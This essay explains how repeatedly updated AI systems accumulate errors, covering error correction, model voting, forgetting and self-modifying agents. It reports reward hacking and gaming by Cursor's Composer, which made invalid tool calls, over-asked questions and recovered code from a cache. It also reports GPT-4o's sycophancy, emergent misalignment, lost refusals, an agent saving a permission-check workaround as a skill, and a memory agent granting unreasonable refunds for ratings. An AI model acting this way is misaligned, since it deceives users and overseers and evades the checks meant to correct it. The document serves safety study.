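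Hardware errors during training often have little effect on the finished model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly the same on both kinds of machine, even as the weights drifted apart. They also *fine-tuned* an existing model, training it further on a particular task. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, and differed from them no more than if the training data had been shuffled.

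The exception was one machine whose loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions. The finished model got none of them right, compared with 90.8% for the model from a healthy machine. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run, but their models recovered with further training. Nightly updates are usually short, so they leave less time for such a recovery. Any sensible test would detect a model that gets everything wrong, but smaller damage could go undetected.

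The loss is also a poor guide to which faults matter. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at 1% of training steps in two small language models. Faults in the calculations that determine which words a model attends to barely disturbed the loss at the time, but left the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other calculations caused bigger jumps in the loss that largely faded.

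The best repair is to recompute the update. Altenbernd and colleagues look for unusual weight changes and recompute the latest training step when they find one, which worked in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. ByteDance replays the same training step on different machines and compares the results bit by bit. Xia and colleagues run only the most vulnerable calculations twice, and their whole protection scheme adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

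Recomputing a training step works because every healthy machine must produce the same numbers from the same weights, data and code once the randomness is removed. Those numbers are the correct message, even if nobody has written them down yet. But they are correct only in the sense that they follow from the training data. If the shop repeats the two-weight assistant's first step on a perfect machine, the first weight will go from 1 to 1.4 again, and six more steps will lead to the same wrong payments.

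### Voting with an unreliable voter

John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, studied the problem of an unreliable decoder in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He asked how a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that take the votes. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of each of three signals, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the voting part gives the opposite of the majority. The output is wrong if the majority is right and the voter fails, or if the majority is wrong and the voter works:

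$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and a voter that fails once in 1,000 votes, the output is wrong about 0.13% of the time. This is more than four times the rate with a perfect voter, but still far below the rate for a single signal. Repeated votes can stop errors from building up through a long calculation if $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, but they can't bring the error rate below $\varepsilon$. With large bundles of redundant wires, von Neumann could make failure of the whole machine as unlikely as he liked, provided the parts were good enough and failed independently.

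An imperfect evaluator therefore doesn't rule out reliable correction. Shared mistakes are the more serious obstacle. Identical copies share all their mistakes, so three copies of tonight's assistant would all vote for every mistake in its weights. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, saw no value in having a model vote with itself, because voting to hide errors relies on the voters having different designs.

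In *N-version programming*, software engineers try to get different designs by having separate teams write the same program from the same specification. They then use whichever output the majority of the programs produce. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

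Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a first screening of 200 tests. In the million test cases that followed, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They should have computed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

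Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which two good programs can easily do. Its 10,469 failures make up more than half of the single-program average. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures hardly changed, from 429 to 419, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the group makes.

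### Why independent programmers make the same mistakes

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave this idea a mathematical form in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. The chance that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is then

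$$E[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}[\theta(x)].$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose every assistant gets the 98% of refund requests that are easy right, and gets the 2% that are ambiguous wrong half the time. Each assistant then has an error rate of 1%. Two of them fail together on 0.5% of requests, 50 times as often as $p^2$ predicts. A vote of three also gets the ambiguous requests wrong half the time, so its error rate is still 1%, even though the assistants make their mistakes independently on each request.

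Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the shop buys a better second model, its mistakes may therefore overlap with the first model's more than the shop hopes.

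Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the mistake. For a learned update, this is like noise that corrupts the decoder as well as the message. If the shop's evaluator and assistant both misunderstand a returns rule, the evaluator will approve the assistant's error.

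A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes doesn't show which one. Models can also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough, and these models are no longer the newest.

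Voting improves the reliability of code, but only to a limited extent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. With three programs, the figure was 43%, and when all the programs came from one model, it fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

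### A tenth of errors in common

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason. Even a small share of such failures can undo most of the benefit of a vote. Suppose each of three assistants is wrong on 1% of requests, as before, but a tenth of those errors are common to all three. On 0.1% of requests, then, all three fail together. On the rest, each fails independently with a probability of about 0.9%, and the vote is wrong if at least two do:

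$$0.001 + 0.999\,(3 \times 0.009^2 - 2 \times 0.009^3) \approx 0.001 + 0.00024 = 0.00124.$$

That is about 4.2 times the rate of 0.000298 for independent errors. In the refund shop, a single assistant would get 1,000 of the day's 100,000 requests wrong. A vote of three independent assistants would get 30 wrong, and a vote of these partly dependent ones would get 124 wrong.

Adding more assistants barely helps. With five, the vote still gets about 101 requests wrong a day, because it removes nearly all of the independent errors but leaves the shared 0.1%. If the errors were fully independent, it would get only one wrong. The same limit applies to layers of safeguards that share a weakness. Language models may share more than a tenth of their errors. In this simple model, if a vote achieved 43% of the possible improvement, well over half of the errors would be common to all three assistants.

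The shop might get some independence by keeping its last three nightly versions and taking a majority vote among them. If tonight's update breaks the handling of sale items, the two older versions will outvote it tomorrow. But if the fault carries over to the next update, two of the three versions will have it the day after, and the majority will be wrong. The vote therefore gives the shop an extra day to notice a bad update, but it also delays every good update by a day. For example, when a new law changes the right answer, the two outdated versions will outvote the correct one for a day.

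When the assistants disagree about a claim, it is more useful for the shop to treat that as a warning and send the claim to a clerk than to count votes. Disagreement is much stronger evidence of a mistake than agreement is of a right answer. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Programs that correct themselves

For some mathematical functions, a faulty program can correct its own answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in work first presented in 1990. Their method needs a function $f$ with a regular structure, such as one for which $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$. Then

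$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

To find $f(x)$, the user picks a random $r$, runs the program on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts. The program runs on $x$ only if $r$ is 0 or $x$, so it doesn't matter much if it always fails on $x$.

For example, a program might compute $f(x) = 3x$, with arithmetic that wraps round at 101 as a clock wraps round at 12. It is correct for 100 of the 101 possible inputs but returns 0 for 20, where the answer should be 60. With $r = 35$, the program returns 64 for $20 + 35 = 55$ and 4 for 35, and subtracting gives the correct answer, $64 - 4 = 60$. Only two of the 101 choices of $r$, 0 and 20, give a wrong result, because both make the program run on 20. If the user does this with three random values of $r$ and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.1%.

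In general, if the program is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, each attempt is wrong with probability at most $2\delta$, whatever $x$ is. The method turns a certain failure on one rare input into a small random chance of failure on every input, and repetition can make that chance as small as the user likes. This makes it a very good remedy for failures with rare triggers.

This method depends on a structure that refund decisions don't have. Two complaints can't be added together so that the right decision on the sum, minus the right decision on one of them, gives the right decision on the other. The shop could reword a claim several times and take the majority decision, since wording shouldn't matter, but a paraphrase usually keeps the trigger. A reworded claim about a damaged sale item is still about a damaged sale item, whereas adding a random $r$ gives the program an unrelated input.

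Structure isn't enough by itself, either. The two-weight assistant's score is a sum, so it has the regularity that the method needs. With the bad weights, a damaged full-price item scores 2.58, an undamaged sale item scores 1, and a damaged sale item scores their sum, 3.58. The decision is still wrong even though these scores are consistent. Self-correction can't fix this, because it repairs a program that computes the right function on most inputs, and this one reliably computes a different function.

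Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method of testing a program has a similar limit. A tester can check on random inputs whether the program's answers satisfy $f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)$, without a trusted copy of the program. But a program that computes $5x$ would pass this test even if it was supposed to compute $3x$, so the tester also needs at least one correct value from outside the program, such as $f(1) = 3$. A few such values can settle a whole function in arithmetic, whereas each clerk's correction in the shop settles one claim and perhaps some others like it.

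### Could error correction keep an AI's goals stable?

People disagree about whether error correction could keep a learning system's goals stable over very long periods. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that it could. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. With it, they argue, people could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values and build institutions that would pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that this would be good, since the values might be terrible.

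The storage part of the argument is sound. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and every New Year a program resets all copies to the majority value. With three copies, the average wait before the majority is wrong is about 3,400 years. With nine, it is about 82 million years. These figures assume that the copies flip independently. If a tenth of the flips hit all nine copies at once, the average wait is only about 1,000 years. But an institution can keep copies in different places, on different hardware, and check them far more often than once a year.

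A stored goal also needs someone to interpret it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store whole AI systems along with the statement of values. The institution could run the original systems to ask them about new questions, and reset or replace any working system whose values had moved away from theirs. Shulman thinks error-correcting codes keep the same programs available to judge later changes, but don't cover every change that learning could bring. Stability under those other changes would need a different basis.

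Forrest Landry, a software engineer and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written shorter accounts of Landry's work, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that any method of keeping an AI safe is a form of error correction. It has to detect or predict the AI's effects, compare them with an internal reference, and correct the difference. But a self-modifying AI keeps producing new code, which acts on a world much more complex than any model inside the correcting process, so some harmful effects will go undetected. Landry and Ellen also expect the surviving changes to be those that help the machinery maintain and reproduce itself, so the missed errors would build up in a dangerous direction.

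Landry also doubts that a small stored directive could govern a huge system that has spent a very long time optimising for something else, and compares this to one person trying to command an auditorium of 100,000 shouting people. The difference in size doesn't seem decisive, though. A password check of a few lines can control access to an enormous database because every request has to pass through it. The check stops working if someone builds a way round it, and a system that can rewrite its own code might do the same to its directive.

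A correcting process also doesn't need to model everything that could go wrong. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without predicting the weather or detecting an open window, because it measures the temperature and can turn on the heating. But it corrects only what it measures, so it would do nothing about carbon monoxide.

Suppose, as a toy model, that each update adds one error on average. Suppose also that 99% of errors leave a measurable trace, and that each later update removes a tenth of the traceable errors still present. The number of traceable errors then levels off at about ten. The other 1% leave no trace, so nothing removes them. There are about ten of them after 1,000 updates and about 100 after 10,000. Correcting traceable errors better doesn't slow this growth. Landry and Ellen's argument depends on some harmful errors leaving no measurable trace until the harm is irreversible.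 That may happen, but they haven't shown that it must. An error that eventually harms people will often become measurable before then.

The speed of change is also partly a choice. The shop could update its assistant monthly instead of nightly and spend the extra time on checks. Ellen replies that designs free to change would outcompete designs kept fixed for inspection. Finnveden and colleagues partly avoid this objection, since the institution they have in mind has enough power to defend itself against rivals. Their claim is about what such an institution could do, while Landry and Ellen are also concerned with a world in which nobody has that power, so both could be right.

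Finnveden and colleagues rely most heavily on the fixed reference copy. Short of a mathematical proof that every update preserves the goal, it is the only tool discussed here that can remove errors nobody has noticed. If the shop resets its assistant every January to a version it audited years ago, it removes all the year's unnoticed errors, along with everything the assistant learned that year. To recover the useful part, the shop has to train on the year's data again, including data from the nights when nobody bought anything in a sale.

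## How can learning from new data break what worked?

Learning from new data can break old behaviour even if every new example is correct, because old and new behaviour depend on the same weights. When the two-weight assistant learned to refund damaged full-price items, the gradient updates had the side effect that it also began refunding damaged sale items.

### Interference between two tasks

A small training step on the new loss changes the old loss by about

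$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step helps with both tasks. If it is negative, the step improves the new task but makes the old one worse, which researchers call *gradient conflict*.

For the assistant, the new task is the full-price item, which should score 3, and the old task is the sale item, which should score 2. After the first training step, the weights are 1.4 and 1. The gradient of the new loss is (−3.2, 0) and that of the old loss is (0.8, 0.8), so their dot product is −2.56. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the next step will raise the old loss by 0.256. The old loss actually rises by 0.358, while the new loss falls from 2.56 to 1.64. The predicted rise is too low because the formula leaves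 out curvature, which is how the gradient changes during the step.

Curvature matters most when a system already handles the old task perfectly. At the starting weights of 1 and 1, the sale item scored 2, so the gradient of the old loss was zero and the formula predicted no increase in that loss. But the first step raised it from 0 to 0.16.

One remedy is to remove the part of each new gradient that would change the old scores. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, use the formula

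$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions to protect. Only the sum of the two weights affects the sale item's score, so the direction to protect is an equal change in both. The first gradient, (−4, 0), becomes (−2, 2), and the step moves the weights to 1.2 and 0.8, which still add up to 2. Further steps take them towards 3 and −1, the weights that are right for both items. Full-price items now need 14 steps instead of seven to pass 2.5. The method works only if the shop knows that sale items need protecting, and the original mistake was that nobody thought of them.

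### How much do large models forget?

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured the regression rate on 12 public tests for almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after a stage of training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and the largest losses were often on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less, contrary to the evidence that forgetting gets worse with size.

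They also corrected for guessing, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions before and after training will seem to forget $0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 19%, of them. Some apparent forgetting is also a failure to use knowledge the model still has. For example, models specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue by writing code, which made the answer hard to extract.

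Each of these comparisons covers a single stage of training. Although a stage can be very large, the results don't show what a hundred small updates in a row would do.

### Refusals lost to harmless training

Models seem to lose their refusals of harmful requests more easily than their knowledge. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with in a standard test rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Qwen's score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by less than five points, so a developer who checked only that exam would have noticed a slight decline and missed the loss of refusals.

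These figures come from training all the weights. *LoRA*, a common method, trains a small add-on to the weights instead. With LoRA, Llama complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000.

Gradient conflict explains only part of the damage. After training on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, Llama still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second selection method helped less consistently. The two-weight assistant's first step suggests why. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has almost no gradient on those requests, so a new gradient has little to conflict with, and curvature may cause most of the damage.

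Guo, Chen and colleagues think the damaged model still recognises harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, the damaged model regained 97% of its lost preference for refusing. After the 100-example training, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful compliance down to 0%, so the damage can be repaired with little data if someone detects it.

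Fine-tuning on maths or code can also make a model less safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems weakened refusals in two models. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that longer training on maths or code generally improved performance on the task but kept reducing safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

The evidence so far comes from single updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested a sequence, training Llama-2-7B on medicine, then law, then programming. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while its general knowledge score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. When they added their gradient projection method and a safety check after each subject that could trigger some retraining, the safety score ended at 85.2, and the model learned the new subjects almost as well as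 without these measures.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Both models ended less safe than they began, but much of the difference in safety between orders depended on which task came last. The damage therefore doesn't simply add up across updates, and a later update can partly hide the damage from an earlier one.

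They also tried *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new data. They added 500 examples of good refusals and good answers to every 5,000 task examples. On Mistral-7B, this cut harmful compliance to 51 percentage points below the original model's, but the model also refused 53 points more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. When they instead trained the model to keep its original output probabilities on the same 500 examples, harmful compliance fell by 5 points and needless refusals rose by 5. The second method would suit the shop better if its starting model was already good, because it preserves the starting model's behavior, including its mistakes.

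Three updates make a short sequence. The refund assistant goes through as many between Monday and Thursday.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

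The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate, though it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

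In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set of wrong answers also made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, had the same effect when the researchers rewarded wrong answers.

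Training a model to give bad advice about cars can also make it misaligned on other subjects. "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" explains this by the characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss because it makes bad advice about cars more likely, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects. The paper links a pattern of activity inside the model to such a "toxic persona". Increasing that activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it improved the behavior of models that had become misaligned.

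Training data can cause misalignment even when some of it is correct. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code. The toxic-persona pattern had already grown stronger at 5%, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. Much smaller shares may be enough if someone plants the bad examples deliberately. As with lost refusals, the repair was easy. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

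Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. By stopping training earlier, they could avoid a statistically detectable effect and keep 93% of the task learning on average. This is encouraging for a single round of fine-tuning, but a system that practises the same task every night does most of its training after the point where they would have stopped.

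Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data about tastes in art and toilet humour. Some rates reported after training on insecure code are similar, so a rate of about 5% isn't enough to show that bad content was the cause.

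A better comparison uses the same prompts with good answers as a control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 of the 13 datasets they used to train eight open models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on 3,202 test items. Training on the controls had almost no effect, which supports the view that bad answers contribute to misalignment. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could be misaligned in different ways, so a developer who tracks only that rate could miss a change from flattery to dangerous advice, for example.

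These experiments all measure the effect of one round of training. They don't show whether the harm from a small amount of bad data every night would build up or whether the good data around it would keep undoing that harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model that learns from its users can get worse because of what they like. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

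OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

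A small change in how the reward is weighted can be enough to break behavior that worked. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant about a hopeless claim. An honest reply scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for user approval, while an encouraging one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the reward and correctness for the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.65 to 0.62. If approval counts for 40%, the encouraging reply scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.60, and training will make it more common.

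Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of ability and behaviour gave generally good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured users' approval, which the update had made the model better at winning.

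By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

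This was a single update in a series. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs reward. The reward is a plausible cause, but we don't know how much of the problem it caused.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

The best public evidence about repeated updates in a real product comes from Cursor, which sells a programming tool with its own model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from people using the current version. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression.

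Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. It reports that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and that the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without margins of error.

The same training also taught Composer to avoid penalties through *reward hacking*, in which a model gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a valid attempt at a task that Composer completes one time in five earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls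 as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking as it became more common, and the number of edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. The refund assistant could develop the same habit if the shop trained it only on the claims it decided by itself, because passing a difficult claim to a clerk would never count against it.

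Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are waiting for the work, because they complain. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The argument depends on that condition, and users don't always object to bad behavior. Programmers notice a missing edit, but many ChatGPT users enjoyed being flattered, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund won't report it.

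Cursor continued to find reward hacking in later models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from real programs. The model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file.

Learning to cheat may also have wider effects. In the *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) experiments, misalignment on other tests rose at about the time a model began to hack its reward, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though they found no broad misalignment. Cursor reports no such effects for Composer.

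### Training on a model's own outputs

A system can also learn from text or decisions that it produced itself. This data is easy to collect, but the system may later train on its own mistakes as if they were correct answers.

Suppose the refund assistant trains on its own past decisions. Let $e_t$ be the share of decisions it gets wrong after $t$ nights, $a$ the share of new mistakes that each update adds, and $f$ the share of training decisions, chosen at random, that clerks check and correct. If each version otherwise copies the mistakes in its data, then

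$$e_{t+1} = (1-f)\,e_t + a.$$

With no checks, an assistant that starts out wrong 1% of the time, and whose error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a night, will be wrong 11% of the time after 100 nights. If clerks correct 5% of the decisions, the error rate levels off at 2%, which is the nightly increase divided by the share corrected (0.1% / 5%).

Rare cases can disappear as well. For example, each version might write 1,000 practice requests for the next, which then reproduces whatever mix it was given. If one request in 1,000 concerns a damaged sale item, there is a 37% chance that the first night's batch contains none, and later versions will then never write one. After ten nights, the chance of having lost the case is about 84%. Keeping the original real requests in every night's data prevents this loss, because they include at least one damaged sale item.

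This is a toy model, and its numbers shouldn't be read as estimates for real systems. Gong and colleagues count training on recursively generated data among the ways that repeated updates can amplify errors, so this evidence is about sequences of updates by design. They add that a narrower range of outputs isn't necessarily a safety failure. They also point to research on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even when the text doesn't openly express them. Reading through the generated data and deleting the bad examples may therefore not be enough.

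Generated data is less risky when something outside the model checks it. Cursor's artificial tasks come from real programs with existing tests, which a wrong solution usually fails. Refund decisions have no such test. New customer requests keep rare cases in the shop's data, but they don't come labelled with the right decision. If the shop treats the assistant's own payments as correct, its next training data will include real claims for damaged sale items, each labelled as a refund to pay immediately.

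## What goes wrong when a system rewrites its code, memory and tools?

A system can learn bad behavior even while its weights stay frozen. An *agent*, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, may save notes, build tools and rewrite its scaffold. People can read these changes but often can't predict from them how the system will behave.

### How an agent changes itself

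The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the changes an agent makes to itself by depth. The shallowest add or revise notes, tools and *skills* (saved procedures for a kind of task). Deeper changes alter the code that organises the agent's work, and the deepest alter the weights.

Notes are the simplest case. After the refund assistant finishes a claim, the model can summarise what worked in a sentence or two, and the scaffold saves the summary. When a similar claim arrives, the scaffold finds the note and adds it to the context. Tools work similarly. The assistant might write a short program that looks up a parcel on a courier's website and save it with a description for reuse.

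An agent can also rewrite its scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, which had a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, a fixed program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The resulting agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on one set of programming problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

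The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues think such proofs are impossible in practice, so they use test scores instead. Their agents couldn't alter the program that managed the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system edit the procedure that produces its later changes, so one bad edit there could affect all of them.

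### Why reading the code isn't enough

Programmers usually review a change by reading a *diff*, a list of added and removed lines. In a scaffold, the effect of a change depends on how the model responds to it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but may confuse the agent in another.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that a harmless-looking change made an agent much less safe. They used a program to optimise how the agent handled ordinary coding tasks. The agent originally wrote one answer, but after 20 rounds of optimisation it wrote three independently and then picked one. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. They found that the selection step could favour a more detailed answer, which for a harmful request meant a more dangerous one.

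A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the last step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, the agent refuses

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time. That is close to the measured rate, although three answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. A reviewer would have seen only a sensible way to get better code. When Shao and colleagues told the last step to pay attention to safety, refusals recovered only to 13.1%.

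Changes that people make by hand can have the same problem. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its public apology, xAI said the cause was an update to the code around the language model, not the model itself. The update was live for about 16 hours and had unexpectedly brought back some old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. xAI said its engineers found the responsible lines by experimenting with different instructions. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because an instruction to match a post's tone is far more harmful when the post is extremist than when it is friendly.

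### Lessons that outlive their conditions

Suppose the dangerous toy is recalled, and for two weeks the clerks approve every claim for a damaged one. Customers are pleased, so the assistant saves a note to refund damaged toys immediately. The note is right during the recall, but the assistant doesn't record that it applies only then. After the recall, the note is a latent fault, and the next claim for a damaged toy bought in a sale will trigger a failure.

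Gong and colleagues describe how this can happen without an attacker, when a system summarises a successful strategy and leaves out the conditions that made it safe. In their example, a coding agent gets past a permission check to finish one task and saves the workaround as a general repair skill. The agent uses the skill in later tasks without any record of the original situation.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of its past conversations and the ratings it received. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each test had only ten requests, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain.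 But the collapse was sudden, whereas two models that Shao and colleagues retrained on tasks the models had generated themselves became less safe gradually.

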